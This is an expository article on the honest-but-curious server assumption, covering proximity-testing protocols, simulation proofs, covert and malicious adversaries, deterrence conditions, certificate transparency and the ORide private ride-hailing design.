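# The honest-but-curious server assumption and whether AI providers meet it

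## What an honest-but-curious server is

In cryptography and privacy engineering, an honest-but-curious (or "semi-honest") server follows an agreed procedure exactly but tries to learn all it can from the messages it legitimately receives. "Server" here refers to whoever operates the machine, usually a company. Engineers rely on the assumption that a server will behave this way when they design services that must process private data without revealing it to the operator.

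In an app that finds nearby friends, a phone sends its location to a server, which tells the user which friends are close. Oleynikov (2022) notes in *Server-Aided Privacy-Preserving Proximity Testing* that most location services expect users to submit their location and trust the service not to abuse it. A cryptographic design requires less trust because the phone disguises the location before sending it, in a way that still lets the server do the matching. The user then has to assume only that the operator does the matching as described, even if it tries to learn all it can from the data it receives.

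### Protocol, deviation and view

A protocol is the set of messages and computations that each party is supposed to carry out. A deviation is any act by the server that the protocol does not allow. Examples in *SPIDER* (2026), a design for looking up database records privately, include sending malformed replies, breaking off midway and refusing selected requests. Its semi-honest server does none of these, but it keeps every query it receives and may analyze them all, since protocols normally allow a server to keep a log.

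The definition that fits this subject best comes from three Oxford researchers, Paverd, Martin and Brown, in *Modelling and Automatically Analysing Privacy Properties for Honest-but-Curious Adversaries*. Their honest-but-curious party is a legitimate participant who "will not deviate from the defined protocol" but will try to learn everything possible from the messages it legitimately receives. This party cannot tap other people's connections. It gets only the messages addressed to it. What it ends up knowing is its view, which they write as

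V = Init ∪ Recv ∪ Ded

where Init is what the party knew at the start, Recv is the messages it received, and Ded is whatever it can deduce from the rest. (The symbol ∪ means "together with".) Cryptography textbooks usually define a view as a party's input, its random choices and the messages it received, and leave deductions out, because anything the party can work out is already a function of those. Paverd and colleagues list deductions separately because they wanted software to check them one by one.

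The friend-finder shows how the three parts fit together. Narayanan, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2011), in *Location Privacy via Private Proximity Testing*, divide the map into numbered cells, so that "is Bob near Alice?" becomes "are Alice's cell *a* and Bob's cell *b* the same number?" (They overlap several grids so that two people on either side of a cell boundary still match.) All the arithmetic is modulo a prime number *p*, meaning that only the remainder after division by *p* counts. For each test, Alice's and Bob's phones use a key they share to derive two fresh random-looking numbers, *k₁* and *k₂*. Bob's phone and the server share a different key, from which they derive a third number, *r*, which is never zero. Then:

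1. Bob's phone sends the server *r*(*b* + *k₁*) + *k₂*.
2. Alice's phone sends the server *a* + *k₁*.
3. The server multiplies Alice's message by *r*, subtracts Bob's message, and sends Alice the result, which equals *r*(*a* − *b*) − *k₂*.
4. Alice's phone adds *k₂* and is left with *r*(*a* − *b*). This is zero exactly when the two cells match. Otherwise it is a random nonzero number, and since Alice does not know *r*, she learns only that Bob is somewhere else.

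For an example with small numbers, let *p* be 101 and put both friends in cell 40, with *k₁* = 17, *k₂* = 55 and *r* = 6. Alice's phone sends 40 + 17 = 57. Bob's phone computes 6 × 57 + 55 = 397 and sends 94, the remainder after dividing by 101. The server computes 6 × 57 − 94 = 248, which leaves a remainder of 46. Alice's phone adds 55 to get 101, which leaves a remainder of zero, so the friends are in the same cell.

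The server's Init holds the accounts, the friendships and the number 6. Its Recv holds 57 and 94, plus a counter that pairs the two messages. The server can deduce nothing from these about where anyone is. The 57 could be any cell plus a suitable *k₁*. If Alice had been in cell 3 and Bob in cell 90, with *k₁* = 54 and *k₂* = 38, the server would have received the same two numbers. For every possible pair of cells, exactly one choice of *k₁* and *k₂* produces those messages, so they are not evidence for one pair over another.

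The server does learn when Alice checks on Bob. Narayanan and colleagues describe another leak in designs where a phone saves effort by sending a message only after it has moved. The operator learns when the user is moving and might be able to tell when they went home for the night. Narayanan and colleagues consider this far less serious than leaking the location itself, which seems right, but it shows that Ded can include information nobody meant to send.

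An honest-but-curious server can sometimes defeat a privacy scheme by deduction alone. The motivating case for Paverd and colleagues is a household electricity meter that reports consumption every 15 or 30 minutes, often enough to reveal what the residents are doing. In one scheme they analyzed, the meter sends these frequent readings under a pseudonym and sends only the monthly total under the customer's name. The supplier can follow every instruction and still identify a customer's detailed readings by adding up those behind each pseudonym and matching the sum to a named total. They also checked a location service in which an intermediary removes users' names from requests before passing them along. This kept the service provider from linking requests to people, but the intermediary still could.

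### How designers prove that the view is harmless

A designer who checks possible deductions one at a time may miss one that the server could make. Cryptographers avoid this problem with a technique called simulation, which *How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017) explains by comparing a real world, where the server receives its messages, with an imaginary one, where it receives nothing secret and so can learn nothing secret. If a program given only what is available in the imaginary world can produce a convincing fake of the server's real view, then the real view reveals nothing secret, because the server could have produced such a view itself.

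More exactly, suppose one party has input *x*, the other has a secret input *y*, and the first party should learn *f*(*x*, *y*). The protocol is secure against an honest-but-curious first party if there is an efficient program, the simulator, that takes only *x* and *f*(*x*, *y*) and produces a view that no efficient test can tell apart from that party's real view, except with negligible probability. (The full definition also requires the simulated view to fit the outputs of both parties, which matters when the protocol computes something random.) In the friend-finder, the server has no input and receives no output, so the simulator is given neither. The proof is essentially that the simulator can pick two random numbers, which look just like the 57 and the 94, given that the keys generate numbers nobody can distinguish from random ones.

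Encryption works in a similar way. Lindell's simulator does not have the real message, so it gives the eavesdropper an encrypted string of zeros instead. If the eavesdropper did noticeably better with the real ciphertext, it would be able to tell the two encryptions apart, which a secure encryption scheme prevents.

A proof of this kind shows only that the view reveals nothing beyond the party's own input and prescribed output, and that output can itself reveal too much. Narayanan and colleagues argue that if the server learned even the yes-or-no result of each test, the leak would become unacceptable as results accumulated over time and across users. That is why only Alice gets the answer. The proof also covers only a party that follows the protocol. Lindell calls this "a very weak adversary model" and notes that for some natural protocols, a party may be able to break the security completely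 just by choosing its random numbers non-randomly.

### The malicious server

A malicious server may depart from the protocol in any way. It can alter, invent or withhold messages, or compute something other than what the protocol specifies. The friend-finder protects fairly well against a malicious server that acts alone. The server can send Alice nonsense so that she never finds Bob, but it cannot convince her that Bob is nearby without guessing the difference between their cells, and it still does not learn where they are.

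Narayanan and colleagues say their protocol fails if the server colludes with Alice. She knows *k₁* and *k₂*, and the server knows *r* and has Bob's message. Together they can take the 94, subtract 55 to get 39, divide by 6 modulo 101 to get 57 (since 6 × 57 leaves 39), and subtract 17 to get Bob's cell, 40. The paper also lists fake profiles and compromised accounts among the threats, so the colluding contact may not be a real friend.

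Semi-honest parties can still collude. The textbook *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* allows several of them to pool their views, so a designer who needs to exclude collusion has to state that as a separate assumption. *P²RAG* (2026), a system that uses two servers to search a private document collection, does this. It takes one technical reason from an earlier Microsoft paper, that collusion may be physically infeasible, and three non-technical ones, that it may be too expensive, illegal or against the parties' conflicting business interests.

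### Why designers choose the weaker assumption

Narayanan and colleagues also built a version that needs no such trust. The server only forwards encrypted messages between the phones, and the location stays private even if the server is malicious and colludes with others, though it can still refuse to deliver messages. But both phones have to be online together and do much heavier arithmetic. The version that relies on trust needs only a few additions and multiplications and 12 bytes of traffic per pair of friends, which makes it attractive for a phone that checks on dozens of friends every few minutes.

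Making a protocol safe against malicious parties generally makes it less efficient. Designers typically attach authentication tags to the data so that the parties can catch tampering, and the tags add computing time and network traffic. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) ran one algorithm under both the honest-but-curious and malicious assumptions, using the same software toolkit and a small network for recognizing handwritten digits. Malicious security raised the time from 183 to 586 seconds and communication from 1.26 to 10.88 terabytes. *Efficient and High-Accuracy Private CNN Inference with Helper-Assisted Malicious Security* (2025) puts the efficiency gap at an order of magnitude for protocols that must withstand a majority of malicious parties.

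How much a designer saves by assuming honesty depends on the task, though. *Silent Guardians* (2026), which evaluates decision trees privately, protects against malicious servers with very little extra traffic: the client sends about 3 kilobytes of additional key material alongside a 210-kilobyte encrypted input. The servers must also perform some extra multiplications, which take 81 milliseconds each. The claim that malicious security requires too much computation or traffic therefore needs to be checked case by case.

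The semi-honest assumption also makes proofs easier, because the party's behavior is known in advance. Designers often build a semi-honest version as a first step towards a stronger one, and many go no further. *MLQENABLER* (2026), a system for running machine-learning queries on encrypted cloud data, still assumes that the adversary is a cloud server that provides the service as specified but may record everything it can access.

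Designers also defend the assumption on the grounds that it describes real companies. Paverd and colleagues make this argument about the energy supplier. The usual attacker in protocol analysis, named after the computer scientists Dolev and Yao, can read, block and forge any message on the network. Paverd and colleagues think this is the right model for an outsider but an unrealistic one for the supplier, because regulation, audits, oversight and the desire to keep its reputation restrain it. They conclude that the supplier's misbehavior will be limited to curiosity, not that customers should trust it.

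That is plausible for a regulated utility. But they list all four constraints in a single sentence, with no evidence of how strongly any of them limits a company's behavior, and the list does not necessarily apply to other businesses. A start-up with a friend-finding app may have no auditor and no regulator that inspects its servers. In that case only concern for its reputation constrains it, and its reputation suffers only if someone discovers the misconduct.

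Aumann and Lindell are much more critical of the assumption in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*. They argue that semi-honest security mainly covers inadvertent leaks, and that it suits only settings where the parties "essentially trust each other" but have other concerns. An example would be two hospitals that want joint statistics without leaving copies of their patients' records on each other's disks. Neither expects the other to cheat, but each worries about what might later leak from the other's storage.

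These are different justifications for the same mathematics. Aumann and Lindell have in mind a party the user trusts, while Paverd and colleagues have in mind one the user distrusts but that outside pressure makes follow the protocol. A service that says "we assume an honest-but-curious server" could mean either, and if it means the second, the assumption is justified only if the pressure is real. Researchers have also described parties between honest-but-curious and fully malicious, such as covert adversaries, who cheat unless they are likely enough to be caught, and malicious-but-cautious providers, who cheat whenever they can do so without leaving verifiable evidence.

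### Tools that reduce the trust needed

Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data it cannot read. A user's phone encrypts its numbers, the server computes on the encrypted numbers, and the phone decrypts the answer. *Versatile and Fast Location-Based Private Information Retrieval with Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) applies this to location services, so a server can answer a query about a place without seeing the user's coordinates. Homomorphic encryption needs little communication but heavy computation, which the survey *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (2025) identifies as the main bottleneck when people use it to run AI models.

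A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor, designed so that the machine's operator cannot read its contents. Data inside it is unencrypted, so programs run at closer to normal speed. The protection can still depend on how the operator behaves. *Proof of Cloud* (2025), for instance, treats the cloud provider's software as untrusted but assumes that the provider will not physically attack the machine.

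Remote attestation is a hardware-signed statement of which software a remote machine is running. The user's device can check the signature before it sends anything. *An Exploratory Study of Attestation Mechanisms* (2022) describes attestation as a way to trust a specific piece of software by verifying that it is authentic and unaltered. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) allows for an attacker with full physical control of the host machine, but must assume that the attacker cannot forge the signatures or extract the signing keys.

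Homomorphic encryption reduces what the server can see, while attestation gives the user evidence about whether the server is running the agreed program, which is otherwise taken for granted under the honest-but-curious assumption. Paverd later worked on attestation, and his research page at the University of Oxford describes a "Trustworthy Remote Entity" that uses it so that users do not have to trust a third party blindly.

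### AI providers and agents

An AI provider is a company that runs AI models on its servers for users, whether or not it developed them. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) describes a provider that holds the model and a client that holds a sensitive prompt and wants a response. In an ordinary chat service, the provider's machines process the prompt as readable text, so the entire prompt goes into what Paverd and colleagues call Recv, and can be read without deducing anything.

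A user-facing agent is an AI system that acts for a user, with access to the user's data and to outside services. Suppose Alice asks one to arrange dinner with Bob if he is in town. The agent may read her calendar, location and recent messages, then write to Bob and book a table. The provider that hosts the agent can receive far more than a cell number. Bob's phone and the restaurant also receive messages, so each has its own view.

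## When the fear of being caught keeps a server honest

A company that controls a server can usually make it depart from the protocol. The most common reason to expect that it won't is that its customers might find out. Damgård, Orlandi and Simkin, in *Black-Box Transformations from Passive to Covert Security with Public Verifiability*, describe a large company that regularly runs secure computations with its customers. They think it reasonable to assume that the company's general reputation is worth more than anything it could earn by tricking a few customers. The designers of ORide, a private ride-hailing system, use the same argument.

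The argument depends on two factual claims: that cheating carries a real chance of discovery, and that discovery would harm the company more than cheating would benefit it. Either claim can be false for a particular company or way of cheating. Cryptographers have worked hard on the first claim but mostly take the second for granted.

### Covert adversaries

In 2007, Aumann and Lindell introduced the covert adversary, which cheats unless it is likely enough to be caught. They think this describes many businesses, because the embarrassment and bad press of being caught would do them too much harm. In their model, the deterrence factor ε is the minimum probability that the honest parties detect an attempt to cheat.

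Their main example uses garbled circuits, a technique for computing on two parties' secrets. Suppose two companies want to know whose bid is higher without revealing the bids. The first company (the builder) writes the comparison as a circuit of logic gates and encrypts it. The second company (the evaluator) can then run the circuit and learn the answer, but nothing else. This works if the builder is semi-honest. A malicious builder could encrypt a circuit that computes something different, and the evaluator could not tell by looking at it.

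Aumann and Lindell have the builder send two encrypted circuits. The evaluator picks one at random and asks for the keys that open it. If the opened circuit is the agreed one, the two companies use the other for the real computation. If the builder tampered with one circuit, the evaluator has a 1 in 2 chance of opening it, so ε = 1/2. With ten circuits the evaluator opens nine, and a single bad circuit goes undetected only if it is the one left closed, so ε = 9/10. Tampering with more circuits doesn't help, because then the evaluator is certain to open a bad one. The check reveals no secrets, because it happens before the builder sends the keys for its own bid.

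Opening circuits does not stop every attack. The evaluator needs a key for each bit of its own bid, and it gets these keys from the builder through a procedure that hides which ones it took. A malicious builder could supply a broken key for "first bit is 0" and a working key for "first bit is 1". If the computation then fails, the builder has learned the bit. The remedy is for the evaluator to split each bit into several random shares, which reveal nothing unless someone has all of them. In the 2010 journal version, Aumann and Lindell give the combined result for ℓ circuits and *m* shares per bit:

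ε = (1 − 1/ℓ)(1 − 2^(1−*m*))

Three circuits and three shares give ε = 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, and ten of each give about 0.9. With only two circuits, ε approaches 1/2 as the number of shares grows but never reaches it.

### Two definitions that failed

It took Aumann and Lindell three attempts to define this kind of security. Their first definition required security only against covert adversaries, meaning those whose messages no efficient test could tell from an honest party's. But even if a test exists, the honest parties may not have it. If the designers wrote the test into the protocol, the cheater would know it and might get around it. The definition also excluded cheaters who accept a small risk of detection. Someone who could read everybody's inputs in every run, with a one-in-a-million risk of being caught, would not count as covert, so a protocol could satisfy the definition without protecting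 against them.

Their second attempt required the protocol itself to catch any cheating adversary with probability at least ε. No protocol can do this. For example, an adversary who cheats in only one run out of a hundred can be caught at most 1% of the time, so ε = 1/2 is impossible.

Under the final definition, if a cheating strategy succeeds with probability *p*, the honest parties must catch it with probability at least ε × *p*. They must also almost never accuse an honest party, since otherwise a real cheater could blame the accusation on a fault in the protocol.

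Covert security does not prevent cheating. An adversary that risks being caught may learn everything, and under the weaker versions of the definition it may keep what it learned even if the other parties catch it. Aumann and Lindell compare this to letting a bank robber keep the money after an arrest. Under the strongest version, a cheater who gets caught learns nothing.

### How much detection is enough

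Asharov and Orlandi, in *Calling out Cheaters*, work out how large ε has to be. Let *U_h* be what a party gets from behaving honestly, *U_c* what it gets from cheating successfully, and *U_f* what it gets when its cheating is discovered. Honesty is the better choice when

ε > (*U_c* − *U_h*) / (*U_c* − *U_f*)

Suppose, for illustration, that a server gains *G* = 10 by cheating and loses *L* = 100 if caught, with honest behavior as the zero point. A company that has copied someone's data usually keeps the benefit even after being caught, so *U_f* is *G* − *L*, and the condition becomes εL > G. With ε = 0.5, the expected loss is 50, which is enough to deter a cheat worth 10. With ε = 0.05, the expected loss is only 5, so the server does better by cheating.

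If the server has to give up the gain when caught, *U_f* is just −*L* and ε must exceed G/(G + L). This lowers the threshold only from 0.1 to 0.091 here, but the difference is much greater when the gain is large relative to *L*. If *G* and *L* are both 100, an ε above one half deters a server that forfeits its gain, but no ε deters one that keeps it. Private information is hard to take back, so the condition for a server that keeps its gain is usually the relevant one.

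The risk of being caught also grows with the number of users a server cheats. Suppose each deviation has an independent 0.001 chance of discovery. The chance that at least one of *k* deviations is discovered is then 1 − (1 − 0.001)^*k*. This is 0.1% for a server that cheats a single user, 50% at roughly 700 users cheated once each, and about 99.995% at 10,000. Concern for its reputation may therefore stop a company from spying on all its customers but do very little to protect one journalist whose messages it particularly wants to read.

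*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) applies the same formula to audits in which the owner of a private dataset reveals a random sample. If each item has a 10% chance of selection, the sample will include at least one of fifty bad items more than 99% of the time, but a lone bad item only 10% of the time. To deter the owner from hiding that one item, the penalty must be at least nine times the gain, even if the owner forfeits the gain when caught. If the owner can secretly draw five samples and show the auditor the best one, the penalty must be at least 99,999 times the gain. Much of the paper's design is meant to prevent this redrawing.

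This calculation can fail in two ways. Detection may not be independent, because a server that can tell which users run checks can cheat only the others. Even near-certain detection may not deter cheating if the total gain grows faster than the penalty. If each of the 10,000 cheats earns 10, the server gains 100,000, far more than a single loss of 100.

### Malicious-but-cautious providers

In *Tests for establishing security properties*, Cheval, Delaune and Ryan argue that the honest-but-curious model is too weak for online services. A provider that wants to keep its customers has a reason to avoid visible misconduct, but "there is simply no reason to suppose" that it will refrain from active attacks it can make undetectably. They instead assume a malicious-but-cautious provider, which avoids cheating only when it would leave verifiable evidence. They ask which tests users can run and what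 is guaranteed if the tests succeed, rather than using a deterrence factor.

One of their examples is certificate transparency. When Alice wants to send Bob something in secret, her software needs Bob's public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only Bob can read. A certificate authority vouches for the key by signing a certificate that links it to Bob's name. A dishonest authority could put Bob's name on a key of its own and read what Alice sends. Certificate transparency requires authorities to record certificates in a public log that can only grow, so that people can find the false ones, but it does not prevent authorities from issuing them.

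Cheval and colleagues model the log as a chain of hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. Each new fingerprint is computed from the latest certificate and the previous fingerprint, so nobody can change an old entry without changing every fingerprint after it. The authority gives Alice Bob's certificate, the current fingerprint and the entries she needs to recompute it. Her software checks that the certificate is in the log and that the log extends the version she last saw.

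Alice's checks can all succeed while the authority is cheating, because it can add a false key for Bob to the log and give her that key. Bob has to search the log for keys in his name that he never registered. Alice and Bob also need to get the log's fingerprint from somewhere other than the authority, which could otherwise keep two logs and show Bob the one without the false key. If they are both looking at the same log and Bob finds no false keys in his name, Alice's secret should be safe, even if no other user has checked anything. Cheval and colleagues state this property precisely but leave the formal proof to future work.

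Bob's test may also come too late for Alice, because the authority may already have read her message. The authority's expectation that Bob will check protects her, but sometimes nobody checks. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that an authority called Fina CA issued twelve certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, the address of a widely used Cloudflare service, between February 2024 and August 2025. Cloudflare learned of them in the days before September 4, 2025, partly through the certificate transparency mailing list. It had no evidence that attackers had used them, and Fina attributed them to internal testing. Cloudflare admits in iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS* that it could not keep up with manual reviews and had not turned on alerts for all its domains. If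 a large internet infrastructure company can overlook such certificates for a year and a half, the owner of a small website probably can too, so the real ε depends on who runs the test as well as on the protocol.

Software can run some tests automatically. Song and Kwon (2026), in *DKVE*, assume that a messaging service's key server may be malicious but wants to protect its reputation. When Alice's phone receives Carol's key from the server, the phone privately asks some of Alice's contacts whether they have the same key for Carol. In simulations on real social networks, this caught about 97% of attacks where ties between users were strong or moderate, but it works less well where ties are weak. Song and Kwon conclude that detection at this rate would deter the server, since users would publicize its misconduct. The simulations support the detection rate but do not show how much the publicity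 would harm the company.

### What reputation cannot restrain

A server that stores and analyzes every message it receives can send users the same replies as one that deletes them. A former employee might reveal the practice, but nothing in the protocol would, so concern for its reputation gives the company little reason to stop. The honest-but-curious model therefore assumes that the server will try to learn what it can from the messages. Designers can't rely on outside pressure to prevent this, so they use cryptography to keep the messages from revealing private information.

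The model also assumes that the server never deviates from the protocol. The reputation argument can't fully justify this, because some deviations are as invisible as private analysis. If the server in Narayanan and colleagues' friend-finder sends Alice nonsense, she and Bob may notice the failure when they run into each other. But if it colludes with Alice to locate Bob, his phone sends and receives exactly what it would have anyway. Fear of scandal gives the company a reason to avoid the first deviation but hardly any to avoid the second, so the reputation argument has to be made separately for each way of cheating.

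Vakarjuk and Pankova (2026), in *PRETTINESS*, reached a similar conclusion when they designed a server to store people's encrypted identity credentials. They considered treating the server as honest but curious, since a reputable institution would run it, but decided that this could be too strong an assumption because even such an institution could cheat silently. They assume the server is honest only where someone could prove to a third party that it had cheated. For example, the server could hide that a credential has been revoked, but the person who revoked it and the business that checked it could together show a judge what the server had done.

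### Evidence that other people will believe

Asharov and Orlandi require proof of cheating to address a weakness in the original covert model. Suppose Bob catches Alice cheating and tells Charlie. They point out that Charlie has no reason to believe Bob, who could have made up the whole record of the exchange. Alice's reputation suffers only with Bob. If Alice is a powerful company and Bob is one of its customers, she may not mind much.

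In 2012, Asharov and Orlandi published a solution called covert security with public verifiability. An honest party who detects cheating also obtains a certificate that anyone can check, and nobody can forge one against an innocent party. Having both sides sign every message would not be enough, because if Bob asks Alice to open a circuit she has tampered with, she can stop replying and leave him suspicious but without proof. Publishing a signed record might also expose Bob's own secrets.

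They solve the first problem by making Alice commit to her answers before she knows what Bob will check. She prepares signed answers to every possible challenge, and Bob receives only the answer to the one he chose. Alice doesn't learn which one that was. If the answer is wrong, he already has her signature on it. They design the certificate to reveal nothing about his input. The resulting protocol is only slightly less efficient than one without certificates. Since public disgrace hurts more than one customer's anger, *L* is larger and a smaller ε is enough, which can save more computing than the certificates use. Damgård and colleagues later showed how to convert any two-party protocol secure against semi-honest parties into one with this kind of protection.

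Certificates do not help much when the cheater can come back under another name. Faust, Hazay and colleagues note in *Financially Backed Covert Security* that people on the internet often know each other only by digital identities, which are easy to replace. In their scheme, each party pays a deposit before the protocol begins. If an honest party submits valid evidence of cheating, a program on a blockchain destroys the cheater's deposit. The program has to recompute only one message of the protocol to check the evidence, which keeps its fees manageable.

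A deposit makes *L* explicit, but it can still be too small. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) studies services in which providers put up a stake and answer queries with an AI model. A provider can save money by secretly using a cheaper model. The service reruns a fraction *c* of the queries and takes a fraction α of the provider's stake *S* each time it catches a cheat. The usual test is that the expected penalty, cαS, must at least equal the saving on one query.

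This test doesn't account for the stake shrinking with each penalty. If the service takes a fifth of a stake of 1,000, the first penalty is 200, the second 160 and the third 128, while the provider saves as much as before on every query. Shang and colleagues find that three existing services pass the usual test, yet a provider could still raise its earnings by roughly 1.5% to 8% by cheating persistently. The problem disappears if the service takes the entire stake at the first offense. Reputation may well shrink in the same way, since a company whose most privacy-conscious customers left after the last scandal has fewer of them to lose in the next one.

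Armour, Mayer and Polo, in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, report that researchers have found large reputational losses when a firm's misconduct harms its customers, suppliers or investors, but not when it harms third parties. This supports the argument that fear of being caught keeps a server honest toward its own customers. It is less reassuring for people whose information the server holds only because a customer mentioned them.

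The penalty can also come from a few powerful organizations instead of the public. Cloudflare notes that Chrome and Mozilla decided to stop trusting certificates that the authority Entrust issued after November 2024, because of concerns about its compliance with security standards. Entrust had to partner with another authority to keep providing certificates that browsers would accept. Few website owners could have imposed such a penalty by switching to another authority.

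### Five conditions

Reputation can be expected to keep a server honest only if five conditions hold, and even then εL must exceed G. A server that fails one of the conditions may still behave well because its staff have scruples or the law is strict, but its reputation is not the reason.

1. The protocol fixes what the server may do. In the friend-finder, the server multiplies, subtracts and sends the result, and anything else is a deviation. If a company promises only to use data "to provide the service", or can rewrite the rules when it likes, it can do things its users would hate without breaking any promise.

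2. Outsiders can detect deviation. Without this, ε is close to zero and the size of the penalty is irrelevant. It has to hold for the deviation in question, and somebody has to be running the test.

3. Detection is believed and costly. An accusation without proof may damage the company in only one customer's eyes. Even a proven one may cost it little if customers cannot easily leave, or if the victims were never its customers.

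4. Whoever decides feels that cost. The inequality compares the gain and the loss of a single decision-maker, but a company consists of many people. An engineer who looks up a former partner's location gets the benefit personally, while the loss of customers falls mostly on the firm. Owners who are about to sell or close the business may not care what people will think of it next year.

5. The server is free to refuse orders to deviate. The argument treats cheating as a choice that the company makes for profit. If a court or government orders it to hand over data or change its software, refusal has a price of its own, which can be higher than the damage to its reputation. Customers may also forgive a company that had to obey, and if the order is secret they may never hear about it.

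## Location matching: the ORide ride-hailing design

Ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft normally collect the exact location of every rider and driver to match them. *ORide* (Pham, Dacosta and colleagues, 2017) describes a service in which a rider can find the nearest driver without the company learning where either of them is. This is harder than the task of Narayanan and colleagues' friend-finder, which only has to tell whether two friends are in the same cell. ORide has to compare the distances between a rider and up to several thousand drivers, all of them strangers.

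### How a rider finds a driver

ORide uses "somewhat homomorphic" encryption, which allows a limited number of additions and multiplications on encrypted numbers. The company divides its territory into zones, and drivers who are free report their zone but not their position. Riders and drivers log in with anonymous credentials, which prove that they have an account without showing whose it is. A request then works like this:

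1. The rider's phone creates a temporary public key and a matching private key for decryption, which it keeps to itself. It encrypts the rider's coordinates with the public key and sends them to the company, along with that key and the zone.
2. The company forwards the public key to the free drivers in that zone. Each driver's phone encrypts its own coordinates with the key and sends them back.
3. The company computes the squared distance between the rider and each driver, (*x_R* − *x_D*)² + (*y_R* − *y_D*)², without decrypting anything, and sends the encrypted results to the rider.
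4. The rider's phone decrypts them, picks the smallest, and tells the company the number of the driver it belongs to.
5. The company notifies that driver. If the driver accepts, the two phones set up an encrypted channel and exchange their exact locations.

Suppose the rider is at (2, 3) and the drivers are at (5, 7) and (3, 3). The squared distance to the first driver is (2 − 5)² + (3 − 7)² = 9 + 16 = 25, and to the second it is (2 − 3)² + (3 − 3)² = 1. The rider's phone decrypts 25 and 1 and picks the second driver. Squared distances are enough because they put the drivers in the same order as the real distances, 5 and 1. The company can compute the squares using only additions and multiplications.

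Pham and colleagues give each driver a numbered slot in one long ciphertext, because a separate ciphertext for every driver would be impractical. With 4,096 drivers, the rider would have to download 744 MB. In the example, the rider's phone encrypts its *x*-coordinate in both slots, as (2, 2). The first driver encrypts (5, 0), the second encrypts (0, 3), and the company adds these to get (5, 3). Subtracting this from (2, 2) gives (−3, −1), and squaring each slot gives (9, 1). The same steps for the *y*-coordinates give (16, 0), and the total is (25, 1). All 4,096 distances fit into a single ciphertext of 186 KB, and the company's computing time falls from 114 seconds to about 0.2. A malicious driver could write into other drivers' slots, but the company can blank out everything except the driver's own slot, which raises the time to about 0.75 seconds.

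When the driver arrives, the phones use a short-range connection such as Bluetooth to check that the company has not tampered with their channel. The rider and driver agree on the fare before setting off, and neither phone reports the drop-off. The driver sends in the signed fare report at the end of the day.

The company therefore sees the pick-up zone and the approximate time, but not a name or an exact place. From the fare reports, it also learns which rider went with which driver on which day, and for how much. If it knows where a rider lives and works, it might recognize the fare for a commute. Pham and colleagues do not consider such trips very sensitive, and note that anonymous electronic cash would hide them.

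### Costs and anonymity

For each request, the rider uploads 372 KB and downloads 186 KB. Drivers use more data overall, because every free driver in the zone has to answer every request, uploading 248 KB and downloading 124 KB each time. Using data from more than 15 million New York taxi rides in October 2013, Pham and colleagues estimated that a driver would need at most 10 GB of mobile data a month with small zones in Manhattan. With larger zones, 60% of drivers would need less than 25 GB. They timed the encryption on a laptop and expected it to be perhaps ten times slower on a phone, where it would still take only hundredths of a second.

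ORide matches riders with drivers by straight-line distance and only within a zone, so it does not always find the best driver. In over 75% of 1,000 test requests, the chosen driver had to travel less than half a kilometer farther than the best one.

Pham and colleagues measure privacy by the anonymity set, the number of rides among which a particular ride is hidden. If the company knows that someone took a ride from the zone made up of Queens and the Bronx on a certain day and wants to know when, it would have to choose among about 26,000 rides. In Manhattan, with each census tract as a zone, about 82% of rides had an anonymity set of at least 50. Larger zones hide riders better but make drivers answer more requests.

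The company draws the zones, so it could in principle draw one around a single rider's house. Pham and colleagues reply that the company would be caught if it lied about how busy a zone was, because ride densities are public and drivers would notice a zone that produced hardly any requests. This is plausible for a zone that stays in place for weeks, but it is less clear that anyone would notice one that existed for an evening.

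### Where reputation comes in

Pham and colleagues allow riders and drivers to be active adversaries, but they assume that the company is passive, their term for honest-but-curious. They also assume that most riders and drivers do not collude with the company, on the grounds that drivers are independent contractors, not employees. They cite reputation only to argue that even a company willing to cheat will not give its users malicious apps, not to justify the assumption that the company is passive.

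All the cryptography in ORide depends on this claim. The app creates the keys and encrypts the coordinates, so a malicious app could send the company the private key. Pham and colleagues argue that outsiders could discover this by reverse-engineering the app or watching what it sends, and that the risk of exposure is "a strong deterrent".

Reputation is a better safeguard for the app than for the company's servers. The app runs on phones the company does not control, so a researcher can check whether it sends what the protocol specifies. Nobody outside the company can inspect its servers this way. But researchers examine the copy of the app they download themselves. If the company could deliver a different copy to one journalist's phone, researchers would probably never see it.

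Later papers on ORide extend the argument to the company's conduct in general. Murthy and Vivek (2022), in *Passive Triangulation Attack on ORide*, write that the company "has a reputation to maintain" and so would typically limit itself to curiosity. They do not mention inspection, and it is hard to see what would damage the company's reputation without it. Kumaraswamy, Murthy and Vivek (2021), in *Revisiting Driver Anonymity in ORide*, are more cautious: they expect a company to keep data secure for the sake of its reputation, but add that nothing prevents a breach if the company turns malicious or an insider searches the data for personal gain.

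### If the company cheats

Pham and colleagues also consider a "covertly active" company, which is close to Aumann and Lindell's covert adversary. Such a company can pose as a rider because it issues the credentials. Drivers then encrypt their coordinates with a public key whose private key the company holds, so it can decrypt them. If it does this continuously, it knows where the free drivers are. When a real rider picks a driver, the company can infer that the rider is closer to that driver than to any other. In the example above, it would know that the rider was closer to (3, 3) than to (5, 7).

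Even then, the rider keeps a good deal of protection. The company learns a rough pick-up area but not the exact spot, the anonymous credentials still hide the rider's name, and the phones do not report the drop-off. The company would learn more by posing as a driver, because the chosen driver receives the rider's exact location and a certificate that the company can trace to an account. But the rider would notice that no car arrived.

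Pham and colleagues add a "proof of ride" to deter the company from inventing riders. The proof is a random number that the driver on an earlier trip signed and the company then signed without seeing. Drivers can check it before they answer a request. Each proof works only once, and first-time riders show their certificate instead. Since the company might invent both the rider and the earlier driver, it must also list every certificate it issues in a public log, as in certificate transparency. A similar log of used proofs stops the company from using one twice.

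Pham and colleagues expect auditors to find fake accounts in the log. This works only if someone checks the log, and Cloudflare's experience with the certificates for 1.1.1.1 shows that a log can go unread for a long time. An auditor would probably need other records too, because each certificate contains only a key and a random number, which look the same for a fake rider as for a real one.

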